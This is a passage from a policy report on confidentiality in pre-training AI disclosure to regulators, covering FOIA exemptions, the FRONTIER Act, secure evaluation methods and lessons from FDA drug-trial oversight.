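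The Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) rejected that test. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The trial judge accepted that publishing the figures could help rival shops but did not consider the harm substantial, so he ordered their release. The justices reversed, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

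The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. Since then, several courts have refused to protect information that an agency had said it would publish, according to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4*. The disclosure form should therefore state which answers the regulator will keep secret.

A separate rule requires agencies to foresee harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, and courts disagree about what counts as harm. The federal appeals court in New York looks for commercial or financial harm to the company, while a trial court in northern California held that a loss of privacy was enough. Either standard would protect a data mixture, but under the New York standard, an agency withholding a failed shutdown test would have to explain how its release would hurt the company's business.

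Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act does, and the appeals court in Washington used to treat the Act as covering everything in the exemption. The Department of Justice notes that this may have changed, because the 2019 decision broadened only the exemption. Some information may now be covered by the exemption but not the Act, which would leave officials free to release it. An AI statute could remove the doubt by forbidding release.

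The FRONTIER Act tries to exempt reports by licensed auditors (IVOs) from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but its wording may be flawed. A statute passed since October 2009 counts as a separate ground for withholding only if it specifically cites FOIA's Exemption 3, according to the Department of Justice's *Congress Passes Amendment to Exemption 3 of the FOIA*. The bill instead cites FOIA as a whole. In 2015 a federal judge rejected an agency's reliance on a newer information-security law that lacked the specific citation, according to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 3*. A court might still honour the bill's clause because its purpose is plain, but adding the correct paragraph number would avoid the dispute.

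The bill also directs the Under Secretary to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", but only for incident reports and risk summaries. If Congress added capability forecasts to the disclosure statement, it should extend this rule and the FOIA clause to them.

### The right to object

Agencies usually warn a company before releasing information it submitted. Executive Order 12600 (1987, Reagan Library) requires them to notify the company and give it reasonable time to object. If an agency rejects an objection, it must explain why in writing a reasonable number of days before release, which gives the company time to sue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows 30 calendar days for objections under *10 C.F.R. § 9.28*.

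The order has two weaknesses for AI developers. It applies only when somebody requests a record, so developers get no warning if the regulator publishes one on its own initiative. It also still defines protected information by substantial competitive harm, the test that the Supreme Court dropped. An AI statute should give developers notice before any release of material they have marked as secret, even if nobody has requested it.

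### Europe and California

Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets and source code, and it binds everyone involved in applying the Act, including outside experts. Authorities may request only strictly necessary information, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The European Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, in principle including those in Britain or the United States, if they have signed suitable confidentiality agreements.

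The deletion rule is sensible, but a regulator that deleted a forecast before the model was finished could never check it against the results. The regulator should keep forecasts and final scores for years, but it could delete the detailed evidence once examiners have compared the forecasts with the scores.

Under California's SB 53, incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from the state's public-records law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) also describes a need-to-know rule for the internal-use assessments. The exemptions don't cover files submitted before training, so if legislators amended AB 1 to require such files, they would need to add an exemption for them.

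### Redactions under the FRONTIER Act

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let developers black out trade secrets and security details in documents they publish. The developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the hidden text for five years. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

However, the bill treats its two kinds of outside review quite differently.

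| | Annual compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the developer may impose | Bans on taking notes, copying or removing material; review on its premises | Reasonable limits, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Must the report describe limits on access? | No explicit rule | Yes |
| What the Under Secretary receives | A redacted report under section 4(c), but an unredacted copy under section 4(f) | The report directly from the IVO, and unredacted supporting materials on request |
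| Disputed redactions | No procedure | The Under Secretary reviews them within 30 days |

The conflict over compliance audits comes from the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. Section 4(c) requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted report and to give officials access to the same redacted report on request. Section 4(f) requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. A developer could argue that the specific rule for audits overrides the general one. The Under Secretary could reply that a developer can comply with both by sending both versions.

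The Under Secretary has the better argument, but the access clause still looks like a mistake, since it gives officials access to a redacted document they already have. Changing "redacted" to "unredacted" would give the clause a purpose and settle the question. The question matters because a developer would black out passages such as an auditor's criticism of a shutdown system.

The rules for IVO reports are better, and Congress should copy them for disclosure before training. It should be more cautious about copying the bill's distribution list, which would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, risk summaries and IVO reports. If all 50 did so, more than 50 government offices, each with its own staff and computers, could hold the same confidential report.

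### What secrecy costs the examiner

Practical safeguards protect secrets by making examination harder, some far more than others.

The regulator could limit access by need to know, letting the statisticians see the small runs and only the security specialists see the cluster's defences. This costs little, but examiners can miss connections. A biologist who sees only test scores won't know that the company has just added a collection of chemistry papers to the training data. At least one senior examiner should see the whole file.

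If examiners review the submission on the developer's premises, no copy leaves the building, so the regulator can't lose one. But a ban on notes and copying would make it nearly impossible to refit a scaling law or compare one engineer's account with another's. Examiners need an on-site computer that runs their own software and a locked cabinet for their notes. If working this way made everything except the repeated capability tests 25% slower, the initial review described earlier would grow from 34 person-weeks to 38.5.

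**Isolated systems.** The regulator could keep files on computers with no connection to the internet. Examiners would lose easy access to outside tools and would have to carry updates in by hand. Staff who find this too slow may start emailing extracts to each other, so the isolated system has to be reasonably convenient.

A developer could submit its test scores without disclosing how it trained the models. This would protect its most valuable secrets, but examiners couldn't judge whether the small training runs resemble the main one or whether the test questions leaked into the training data.

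The developer could disguise the figures in its loss forecast before sharing them. It would divide every compute figure by one secret number, then subtract a second from every loss and divide the result by a third. The scaling law would keep its shape, so an outside statistician could still check how well it predicts the largest runs. She would learn α, the rate at which loss falls, but not how much compute the company needs to reach a given loss. Anyone who knew the real compute of even one run could recover the other compute figures, so the disguised data is better shared with outside specialists than published.

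**Sending the software to the data.** Examiners could write their analysis using invented data and have the developer's system run it on the real records. OpenSAFELY, a British health-research platform, works this way. In 2020 its researchers analysed the records of more than 17 million adults to identify who was most at risk of dying from Covid-19, without removing the records from the systems that held them. This method works well for planned questions but less well for noticing a strange entry in a log, and a dishonest developer could supply altered records, so examiners should also inspect some originals on site.

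### Tests that neither side can see

Sometimes both sides have secrets. A developer doesn't want to hand over its preceding model, and the government doesn't want to reveal its cyberattack test, because the developer could train the next model on the questions. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, can protect both secrets. Each side puts in its material, checks that the enclave is running the software they agreed on, and receives only the final score.

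*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a trial of this by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The trial used harmless stand-ins, including GPT-2, a small public model. It showed that the procedure works, but not that it could handle a test in which a frontier model attacks a simulated network.

Speed shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, found that confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Security is a bigger concern. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that secret keys could be extracted from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a developer would have if the enclave sat in its own data centre. A neutral site with guards from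 both sides would be safer.

Examiners also can't detect cheating from a score alone, so the two sides could agree beforehand that the enclave will release a random 5% of the test records for examiners to read on site.

Other methods rely on mathematics instead of sealed hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At that speed, one proof for each of the 500 hacking problems would take about five days, and a real attempt by a frontier model would involve far more computation, so for now these proofs are better suited to spot checks.

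Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result from figures they keep private. Suppose three developers forecast scores of 55%, 40% and 70%. Each splits its figure into two random-looking numbers and sends them to separate servers:

| Developer | Server 1 | Server 2 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 812 | −757 | 55 |
| B | −301 | 341 | 40 |
| C | 129 | −59 | 70 |
| Total | 640 | −475 | 165 |

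Neither server learns any developer's forecast, but their totals add up to 165, so the average is 55%. Real systems use much larger random numbers. The Boston Women's Workforce Council used this kind of method to study pay. In 2016, 69 employers contributed data on about 112,600 workers without having to show their payrolls to anyone else, and the results showed that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned.

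A regulator could use the same method to publish an industry average or compare forecasts with a foreign government. But it couldn't tell whether a company had entered its real forecast, so it would still have to examine the individual files.

### Spies and stolen files

Legal penalties won't stop a foreign intelligence service, and several governments have lost information similar to what developers would disclose. In 2016, hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole unpublished earnings reports, including some that companies had submitted only to test the system. According to the commission, traders used the stolen information before at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

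In 2020, hackers took Covid-19 vaccine documents that drug companies had submitted to the European Medicines Agency. They later published some, including versions altered to undermine trust in the vaccines. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the emails of Gina Raimondo, who then led the US Commerce Department, where the FRONTIER Act would put its new regulator.

A breach can also make companies less willing to cooperate. In 2025, a US banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, disclosed that intruders had been reading its emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back the information they shared electronically with the regulator. Developers might likewise share less with an AI regulator after a similar breach, even though it would need to ask them more questions at that point.

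Developers have trouble keeping secrets too. In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI systems. So the regulator should be judged by the risk it adds, mostly by gathering every company's plans in one place.

The regulator should store each developer's file in a separate system with its own encryption key, and keep all the files out of email. Suppose one system holds ten developers' files and has a 2% chance of a breach each year. Spies would steal an average of 0.2 files a year. Ten separate systems, each with the same 2% chance, would lose just as many on average, but one successful attack would no longer expose all ten developers' files, and each system would be a less tempting target.

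None of these measures would reliably stop an insider like Littlejohn. The only complete protection against theft from the regulator is for the regulator not to hold the material. This matters most for material that would directly help an attacker. For example, a list of weaknesses in a cluster's defences could help someone steal the model itself, which would be worse than losing the plan for it.

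### Three levels of access

Belfield suggests making some information public and giving some only to the government. For instance, a company could publicly state whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only the government its level on the RAND scale. The sample below adds a third category for material that never leaves the developer's premises. Information in the public column becomes public when the company files, unless the column gives a later time.

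| Item | Public | Sent to the regulator | On the developer's premises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Total compute, after release | Dates, compute, parameters, tokens and cluster location | Detailed training settings |
| Data | Whether it includes biological sequences | Main types of source, approximate shares and a summary of the filtering | Exact mixture, full list of sources and filtering software |
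| Preceding model | Main test scores, if already released | All scores and how testers got them | Weights and complete test records |
| Small runs | Nothing | Disguised results and the accuracy of the fit | Original results and logs |
| Capability forecasts | Forecasts beside actual scores, after release | Forecasts, ranges and the chance of crossing a risk threshold | Drafts and internal forecasts that disagree |
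| Monitoring and shutdown | Date and result of the last test, once any fault is fixed | Date, result and who can stop the run | Technical design and a live demonstration |
| Security | Whether it meets the company's commitments | RAND level and outside assessors' conclusions | Network plans and known weaknesses |
| Evaluators | Names and weeks allowed for testing | Their access and resources | Nothing |

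Training dates are commercially sensitive. Belfield sees a case for publishing them as well, so that schools, job centres and others could prepare for the new model, but the regulator can warn public bodies privately. Belfield also expects it to become increasingly obvious where frontier runs take place, so hiding the location of the largest clusters may soon be pointless. It is still worth concealing which run is happening at which cluster.

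Inspecting the items in the on-site column in person is less convenient for examiners, but it doesn't reduce their access. If they can't do their work properly there, they should be able to ask for a copy.

### Settling a disputed claim

A disagreement over secrecy must not become a way to delay the review, which has only 30 days. The regulator could settle disputes as follows:

1. The developer assigns each item to a level and gives a specific reason for keeping it secret. A senior officer certifies that the company really does keep it private, as a federal rule in the eCFR already recommends for other business information.
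2. Examiners can read every item on site from the first day, even if they dispute its level.
3. If they want their own copy of an on-site item, the developer has three working days to object. An official outside the review team decides by the end of the next working day. If they asked on Monday 8 February, they would have an answer by Friday 12 February, 17 days before training began on 1 March.
4. If the regulator wants to publish an item, or somebody requests it, the developer has 30 days to object. The regulator explains its decision in writing and waits another 21 days before publishing, so that the developer can go to court.
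5. A secrecy claim expires five years after the model's release, or after its last internal use if the company never releases it, unless the developer justifies an extension.

Some agencies already set expiry dates for confidentiality. One federal board ends its protection after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period, according to FindLaw. Five years seems long enough for most AI training methods because they change quickly, but details of a cluster's defences may need protection for as long as the cluster operates.

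The procedure also needs a penalty for claiming that everything is secret, as drug companies nearly did in Oregon. If the official rejected more than half of a developer's disputed claims, the developer could be required to justify all the others again and pay for the extra review.

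## What does the FDA's handling of clinical trials teach?

Since 1963, American drug companies have had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a confidential file, called an investigational new drug application (IND), before they first test a new drug in people. The IND is probably the closest working model for disclosure before training. The FDA's experience also shows what can go wrong when a regulator knows far more than the public. The comparison has limits, mainly because an IND describes a substance that already exists.

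### From the laboratory to the market

A company with a promising antidepressant can test it on cells and animals without an investigational new drug application (IND), but it must file one before giving the drug to a person.

The federal regulations in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* require the company, known as the sponsor, to describe its plans for the coming year, how it makes the drug and checks its purity, and the laboratory and animal results that led it to conclude that a human trial would be reasonably safe. The sponsor must also name the people who reached that conclusion and give their qualifications. A separate plan for each trial covers who may take part, the highest dose and how doctors will watch for side effects.

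How much the sponsor must submit depends on the drug's novelty, its known risks and the stage of testing. Plans for the first trials can be fairly brief except where safety is at stake. The sponsor can also refer to material it has already filed. This would suit AI developers too, since much of a company's security plan will be the same from one training run to the next.

If the FDA received this file on 30 January 2027, the trial could begin on 1 March. The trial needs approval from an independent ethics board, but not from the FDA. The IND is stricter than disclosure alone because the FDA can stop the trial, but milder than an approval requirement because the trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond.

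The FDA stops a trial by imposing a clinical hold. It can do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running the trial are unqualified, or if the application is misleading or has too little information to judge the risk. For larger, later trials, it can also impose a hold if the plan clearly cannot answer the trial's question. One example in the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* is a trial that would dose every volunteer at the same time with a product likely to cause sudden, unpredictable reactions.

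Suppose the FDA found that problem in the antidepressant trial. It would normally try to settle the matter with the sponsor first. If that failed, it could impose a hold by telephone on 26 February and would have to send written reasons by 28 March. If the sponsor sent a complete reply on 20 April, the FDA would answer by 20 May. If the FDA found the reply satisfactory, the trial could start no more than 80 days late.

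Holds are fairly rare. The FDA's drug centre put 125 of the 1,410 investigational new drug applications it received in 2013 on hold, or about 9% (Lapteva and Pariser, 2016). The power still matters, since sponsors presumably prepare their files carefully to avoid a hold.

The table shows the main steps, with the relevant sections of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Step | What the rules require or allow | Section |
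|---|---|---|
| IND | The sponsor files before first testing the drug in people | 312.20, 312.23 |
| Start | The trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the file, or sooner if the FDA agrees | 312.40 |
| Clinical hold | The FDA can delay a trial or suspend one already under way | 312.42 |
| Phase 1 | Usually 20 to 80 people; how the body handles the drug, and side effects as the dose rises | 312.21 |
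| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients; whether the drug seems to work, and its common short-term risks | 312.21 |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients; overall benefits and risks | 312.21 |
| Changes | The sponsor files an amendment before making a significant change | 312.30 |
| Signs of danger | The sponsor reports within 15 days, or seven for an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 312.32 |
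| Progress | The sponsor reports every year | 312.33 |
| Marketing | The sponsor applies for approval, and cannot sell the drug without it | 314.50, 314.105 |

Two details of these rules would be useful for AI. The sponsor must report worrying results from anyone's research, including animal and laboratory studies. An AI developer could likewise be required to report when an outside researcher finds a dangerous ability in its previous model. A drug sponsor can also change a trial at once to remove an immediate hazard and tell the FDA afterwards. An AI developer should be free to shut down a training run that is going wrong without waiting for the regulator to process an amendment.

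If the trials go well, the sponsor applies to sell the drug. Another eCFR rule requires the FDA to use scientific judgement to decide what kind of evidence each drug needs, and how much, so there is no fixed score to reach. When an application isn't ready for approval, the agency sends a "complete response letter", which replaced two older kinds of letter under FDA's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008).

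### Who does the work, and who pays

The FDA's drug centre had more than 5,000 staff before the government cut jobs in 2025, over a hundred times the 40 people estimated earlier for ten AI submissions a year. But the centre reviews more than a thousand new INDs a year, along with marketing applications, and oversees drugs already on sale.

Drug companies pay for most of this work. In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a marketing application with clinical data, and it also charges annual fees for approved drugs. Filing an IND is free. This arrangement works for drugs because a company can't profit from a drug until it reaches the market. It would work badly for AI because a developer could train a model, use it internally for years and never apply to release it. An AI regulator would need to charge when the developer files, or every year.

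Fees have given the FDA enough money to hire specialists and meet its deadlines, which are typically ten months after it accepts a standard application for a new drug. The agency negotiates the fee programme with the industry every five years, and the current programme expires in September 2027. Critics worry that these negotiations make the agency too attentive to the companies' wish for speed.

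Fee income doesn't fully protect a regulator from politicians either. In March 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare the reviewers, but reviewers depend on colleagues who manage records, write policy and arrange inspections. Cuts would hurt the 40-person AI team even more, since losing two or three biologists could leave nobody to check the biology tests.

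### What the FDA knows and the public doesn't

The FDA will not confirm that an investigational new drug application (IND) exists unless its existence is already public. Until the FDA approves the drug, it normally releases nothing from the marketing application, though it may release selected summaries, for example when outside advisers meet to discuss the drug.

| Stage | What the FDA sees | What the public sees |
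|---|---|---|
| Before the first trial | The whole IND | Only what the sponsor announces |
| During the trials | Amendments, safety reports and annual reports | A registry entry for most trials after Phase 1 |
| Marketing application | Full trial reports and data | The sponsor's announcements and any summaries the FDA releases |
| Rejection | Its own letter and the evidence behind it | Since 2025, many of the letters, with redactions |
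| Approval | Everything filed | The FDA's reviews and much of the safety and effectiveness data, but not manufacturing methods |

Some of this secrecy protects little. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025) cites a study which found that sponsors had themselves disclosed 97.6% of marketing applications filed in 2016, mostly within a week and usually through press releases or investor filings. AI developers also often tell investors about their next models, so a regulator should check whether a date or forecast is already public before promising to keep it confidential.

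After approving a new drug, the FDA publishes its scientists' reviews, generally within 30 days if the drug has a new active ingredient. The reviews can include doubts about a trial's design and disagreements among staff. Researchers can compare the reviews with what the company has published, and one such comparison exposed a serious problem with the medical literature.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

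Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, searched medical journals for each trial in the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. The files held 74 trials with 12,564 patients, figures also given in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Number of trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
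|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. In the FDA's files, only 38 of 74 trials (51%) did. The unpublished trials included 3,449 patients.

The missing trials made the drugs look better than they were. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* notes that all 12 drugs had smaller effects in the FDA's data than in the journals. The reduction ranged from 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 41% for nefazodone. The share of trials with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion. The inflated results misled doctors and patients, but the FDA did not base its approvals on them, since the drugs still beat a placebo in its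 data.

The FDA knew about the missing trials because sponsors had to file their plans before starting. A company that disliked a result could keep it out of a journal, but the FDA still had a record of the trial. This is the best evidence from medicine for asking AI developers to list their planned tests before training. If a developer files a schedule of ten biology tests and later reports four, the regulator can ask about the other six, which it might never have known about without the schedule.

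But the FDA's knowledge did little to help doctors until outsiders compared its files with the journal articles, years after most of the trials had ended. If an AI regulator collected honest information but never published any of it, a similar gap could exist between its files and developers' marketing.

Reporting has since improved, but not completely. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants and found that about half of the negative trials were still either unpublished or published as if they were positive.

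### Public registration and weak enforcement

A 2007 law meant to close the gap requires sponsors to register most trials after Phase 1 on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must normally post a summary of the results there within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, but they can delay this if the FDA has not yet approved the drug. The registry entry must name the outcomes the sponsor plans to measure, so readers can see if the sponsor later reports different ones.

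Many sponsors missed the deadline for reporting trial results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that sponsors had reported results on time for 41%, late for 23% and not at all for 36%. The FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than four years after the detailed rules took effect. By the end of 2024 it had issued a handful of notices and no fines.

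Sponsors have a stronger reason to file an IND than to post their results, because they can't lawfully start a trial without filing, but by the time results are due they have usually got what they wanted from the trial. This is an argument for requiring AI developers to submit the most important evidence before training starts, while they still need something from the regulator. A developer will have less reason to report how its forecasts turned out once the model is earning money, so a regulator could refuse to accept its next submission until it has reported those results.

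### Europe's more open approach

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, adopted a policy in 2014 of publishing the clinical reports companies submit, once it has assessed the drug. These reports run to thousands of pages and describe how a trial was designed, what happened and how the company analysed the data. The agency removes patients' identities and lets companies propose redacting commercially confidential information, but it doesn't have to accept these proposals.

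In its first year of publication, starting in October 2016, the EMA released about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. It made companies justify each commercial redaction they proposed and accepted only 24% of them. The accepted redactions affected just 0.01% of the pages. This experience is relevant to Oregon, which received excessive secrecy claims from drug companies.

The policy also had practical problems. The EMA suspended most publication in December 2018 as it prepared for its Brexit move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed only in September 2023, starting with new active substances. Preparing so many pages for release takes a lot of staff time, and an AI regulator with 14 examiners could not spare it during a training run.

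PTC Therapeutics, which makes a drug for a rare muscle disease, went to court to stop the EMA from giving another company most of a trial report. MSD Animal Health brought a similar challenge over safety studies of a veterinary medicine. Both argued that the agency should presume such reports entirely confidential.

In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected both appeals. It held that the EMA did not have to apply a general presumption of secrecy, and that a company must explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm its interests. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not purely hypothetical. An adviser to the court had recommended the opposite result.

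These rulings concerned requests made after the EMA had authorised the drugs. They would make it harder for an AI developer to keep an entire file secret long after a model's release, when the test results might have little commercial value left, but they don't mean that the public could see the developer's plan before training.

### Publishing the rejections

For decades, the FDA said little about the drugs it turned down, and companies gave their own accounts. Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 complete response letters with the companies' press releases. The companies mentioned only 93 of the 687 points in the letters, or 14%. The FDA asked for a new safety or effectiveness trial in 32 letters, and companies mentioned this in 19 cases.

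In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 letters for other applications and said it would publish future letters promptly. It still removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from them. The letters let other companies learn from failed applications and let investors check whether a sponsor has described a rejection honestly.

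The legal basis for the newer policy isn't entirely secure. The Center for Science in the Public Interest quotes an FDA regulation that bars release of data from an application before approval, even if the application's existence is public, and recommends changing it. The Center also suggests that the FDA could avoid some disputes by telling sponsors, when they file, which information it won't treat as confidential. An AI regulator could do the same on its disclosure form.

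### How the steps compare with AI

The table matches each feature of the drug system with its nearest equivalent for frontier AI.

| Drugs | AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests, without an IND | Small training runs and tests of the preceding model | Fairly well; both use a stand-in to predict the real thing |
| IND before the first human trial | Submission before a large training run | Partly; the drug exists, but the model doesn't |
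| 30-day wait | Submission 30 days before the run | Well, though 30 days matters more in AI |
| Clinical hold | Power to block or pause a run | Well, but disclosure alone would not include it |
| Three phases | Checkpoint tests, internal use, limited release, general release | Partly; developers can overlap or skip stages |
| Amendments | Updates when the training plan changes | Well |
| Safety reports | Reports of surprising scores and incidents | Well, but AI needs much shorter deadlines |
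| Registered trials | A list of planned evaluations | Well, if the regulator can keep the details secret |
| Approval before sale | Approval before release | Better than approval before training, because testers have a model |
| Reviews published after approval | Forecasts and actual scores published after release | Fairly well; training methods could stay secret |

AI development moves faster than drug development, which affects several rows. A new drug may take eight years to get from its first human trial to approval, and a 30-day wait is about 1% of that. The pretraining run in the specimen lasts 102 days, so the same wait adds nearly a third to its length. Drug reporting deadlines would also be too slow for AI accidents. OpenAI's September incident was over within hours, so a report 15 days later could not have helped anyone contain it.

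### A drug in a bottle

The FDA can ask for a sample of the antidepressant, but an AI regulator has to rely on forecasts until the model exists.

Drug testing also involves forecasts, and they sometimes fail badly. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after taking an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at a five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. British regulators had allowed the trial. The researchers had dosed the volunteers only minutes apart, too close together to stop when the first became ill. All six survived. Regulators kept animal tests but tightened the rules for choosing a first dose and asked researchers to leave more time between volunteers.

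The FDA is also becoming more willing to rely on predictions. In December 2025 it issued draft guidance that would let sponsors shorten or skip six-month monkey studies for certain products, according to Jones Day's *Trump Administration Updates for the Life Sciences Industry Q1 2026* (2026). Sponsors could instead use computer models of toxicity, miniature organs grown from cells, and data on human safety. Predictions about a new antibody can draw on many earlier antibodies, whereas an AI developer has only a few earlier frontier models to draw on, and each new one may be trained quite differently.

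A sponsor files an IND after making the drug, just before the first person is exposed to it. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a filing before staff first use a finished model, or before testers connect it to the internet. The drug analogy therefore supports a risk assessment before internal use, as in California's AB 1, better than it supports a duty to disclose before training.

Regulators still have good reasons to ask for disclosure earlier with AI than with drugs. A model can misbehave during training, whereas an untested drug does nothing while it sits in a laboratory. Volunteers in a Phase 1 trial have also agreed to take the risk, unlike the companies whose systems AI models broke into in 2026.

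### Defined uses and patents

The FDA judges an antidepressant mainly by whether its benefits for people with depression outweigh its risks. A frontier model has no such specific purpose. It might help one user find a flaw in her company's software and help another attack a hospital, and nobody can add up the benefits and harms of every use in advance. Requiring approval would force an AI regulator to roughly weigh them anyway, whereas requiring disclosure would let it concentrate on a few serious dangers.

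Like AI models, drugs can be used in ways their regulator never considered. Once a drug is on sale, doctors can prescribe it for other conditions, and the FDA largely leaves those decisions to them. The agency can regulate a drug without knowing every use because it has at least one use against which to judge the evidence. An AI regulator could similarly specify tests of cyberattack or biology capabilities, though good results would provide no evidence about dangers it hadn't thought to test for.

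Disclosure also harms drug companies less than it would harm AI developers. A patent on a new drug lasts 20 years from filing, and American law usually stops makers of generic copies from relying on the sponsor's data for about five years. If the FDA publishes a trial report, a competitor still can't sell the same drug. Nothing comparable protects a data mixture or a reinforcement-learning method, so an AI regulator should be more cautious than the EMA about publishing how a model was trained.

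### Should there be an FDA for AI?

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that lawsuits and criminal trials would be poorly suited to systems whose behaviour even their makers couldn't fully explain or predict. He proposed a federal agency that could build up expertise and act before people were hurt. Its powers could range from setting standards and requiring disclosure to approving the most dangerous algorithms before they reached the market. Disclosure before training would be towards the milder end of that range.

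Stein and Dunlop (2023) reached similar conclusions in *Safe before sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They proposed putting the burden of proof on developers and giving regulators direct access to evidence throughout a model's life, with approval at important stages. They also noted weaknesses in the FDA's system, including its reliance on companies' own evidence and its weaker oversight of products already on sale. Both would be problems for AI, because developers run most of the tests and models can change after release.

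*Lessons from the FDA for AI*, a 2024 report by the AI Now Institute, examines where the agency's power comes from. The FDA has the most influence before a drug reaches the market, because the company can't earn anything from the drug without its approval. It has also made companies gather evidence they might otherwise have had no reason to collect, especially about whether drugs work. AI developers, by contrast, rarely have to prove that a model delivers the benefits they advertise. The report doesn't recommend simply copying the FDA for AI.

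Carpenter and Ezell (2024) were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power. The two argue that approval fits frontier AI poorly if regulators apply it too simply. The product is hard to define when a model keeps changing and other companies build on it. Some of the harms are too poorly understood for anyone to estimate their probability, and they may spread from one system or user to others. Responsibility is also divided among those who train, adapt and run the model.

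These objections apply less strongly to disclosure. A developer can describe a specific training run even if the eventual product is hard to define, and it can admit that it doesn't know the probability of a harm. But disclosure doesn't resolve divided responsibility, because if another company later adapts the model for biology, the original developer's file won't describe that work.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic about approval. It proposes one decision before large-scale training and another before deployment, for the largest projects only. But it also describes several preparations that governments should seriously pursue before applying approval to frontier models. The decision before training would be harder because officials would have to base any refusal on a forecast. The specimen submission's range of 25% to 80% for the hacking score would justify many questions, but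 it would be a weak basis for approving or banning a run.

Researchers have long disputed how much the approval process holds back new drugs. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the stricter drug law of 1962 had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market. Others have questioned how much of the fall the law caused, partly because the number of new drugs was also falling in other countries. Either way, delaying a useful drug harms the people it would have helped. They are harder to identify than people injured by a dangerous drug, so officials may worry too little about them. The same would be true of people who would have benefited from medical research that a delayed AI model could have sped up.

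### The analogy in Washington

In 2026 the Trump administration both used the FDA comparison and rejected it. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would require models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

The order President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker, providing for voluntary access of up to 30 days before release. The IND's waiting period is also 30 days, but a drug sponsor can't opt out of it. David Sacks said the same day that the order was not an "FDA for AI" and that it expressly forbade new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* argued that a classified evaluation by the National Security Agency isn't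 a safety review, because it informs an intelligence agency, but not the public, of what a model can do.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, was blunter a month later, telling the Financial Times in an interview that "there will not be an FDA for AI" (quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). He thought a central agency would slow progress and force companies to hire teams of lawyers before releasing a model.

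Only weeks earlier, however, the government had made Anthropic withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused the launch of an OpenAI model, even though there was no FDA for AI. The clinical-hold rules would have entitled each company to written reasons within 30 days and an answer within 30 days of a complete reply. Companies that fear red tape might prefer those protections to an intervention with no published procedure.

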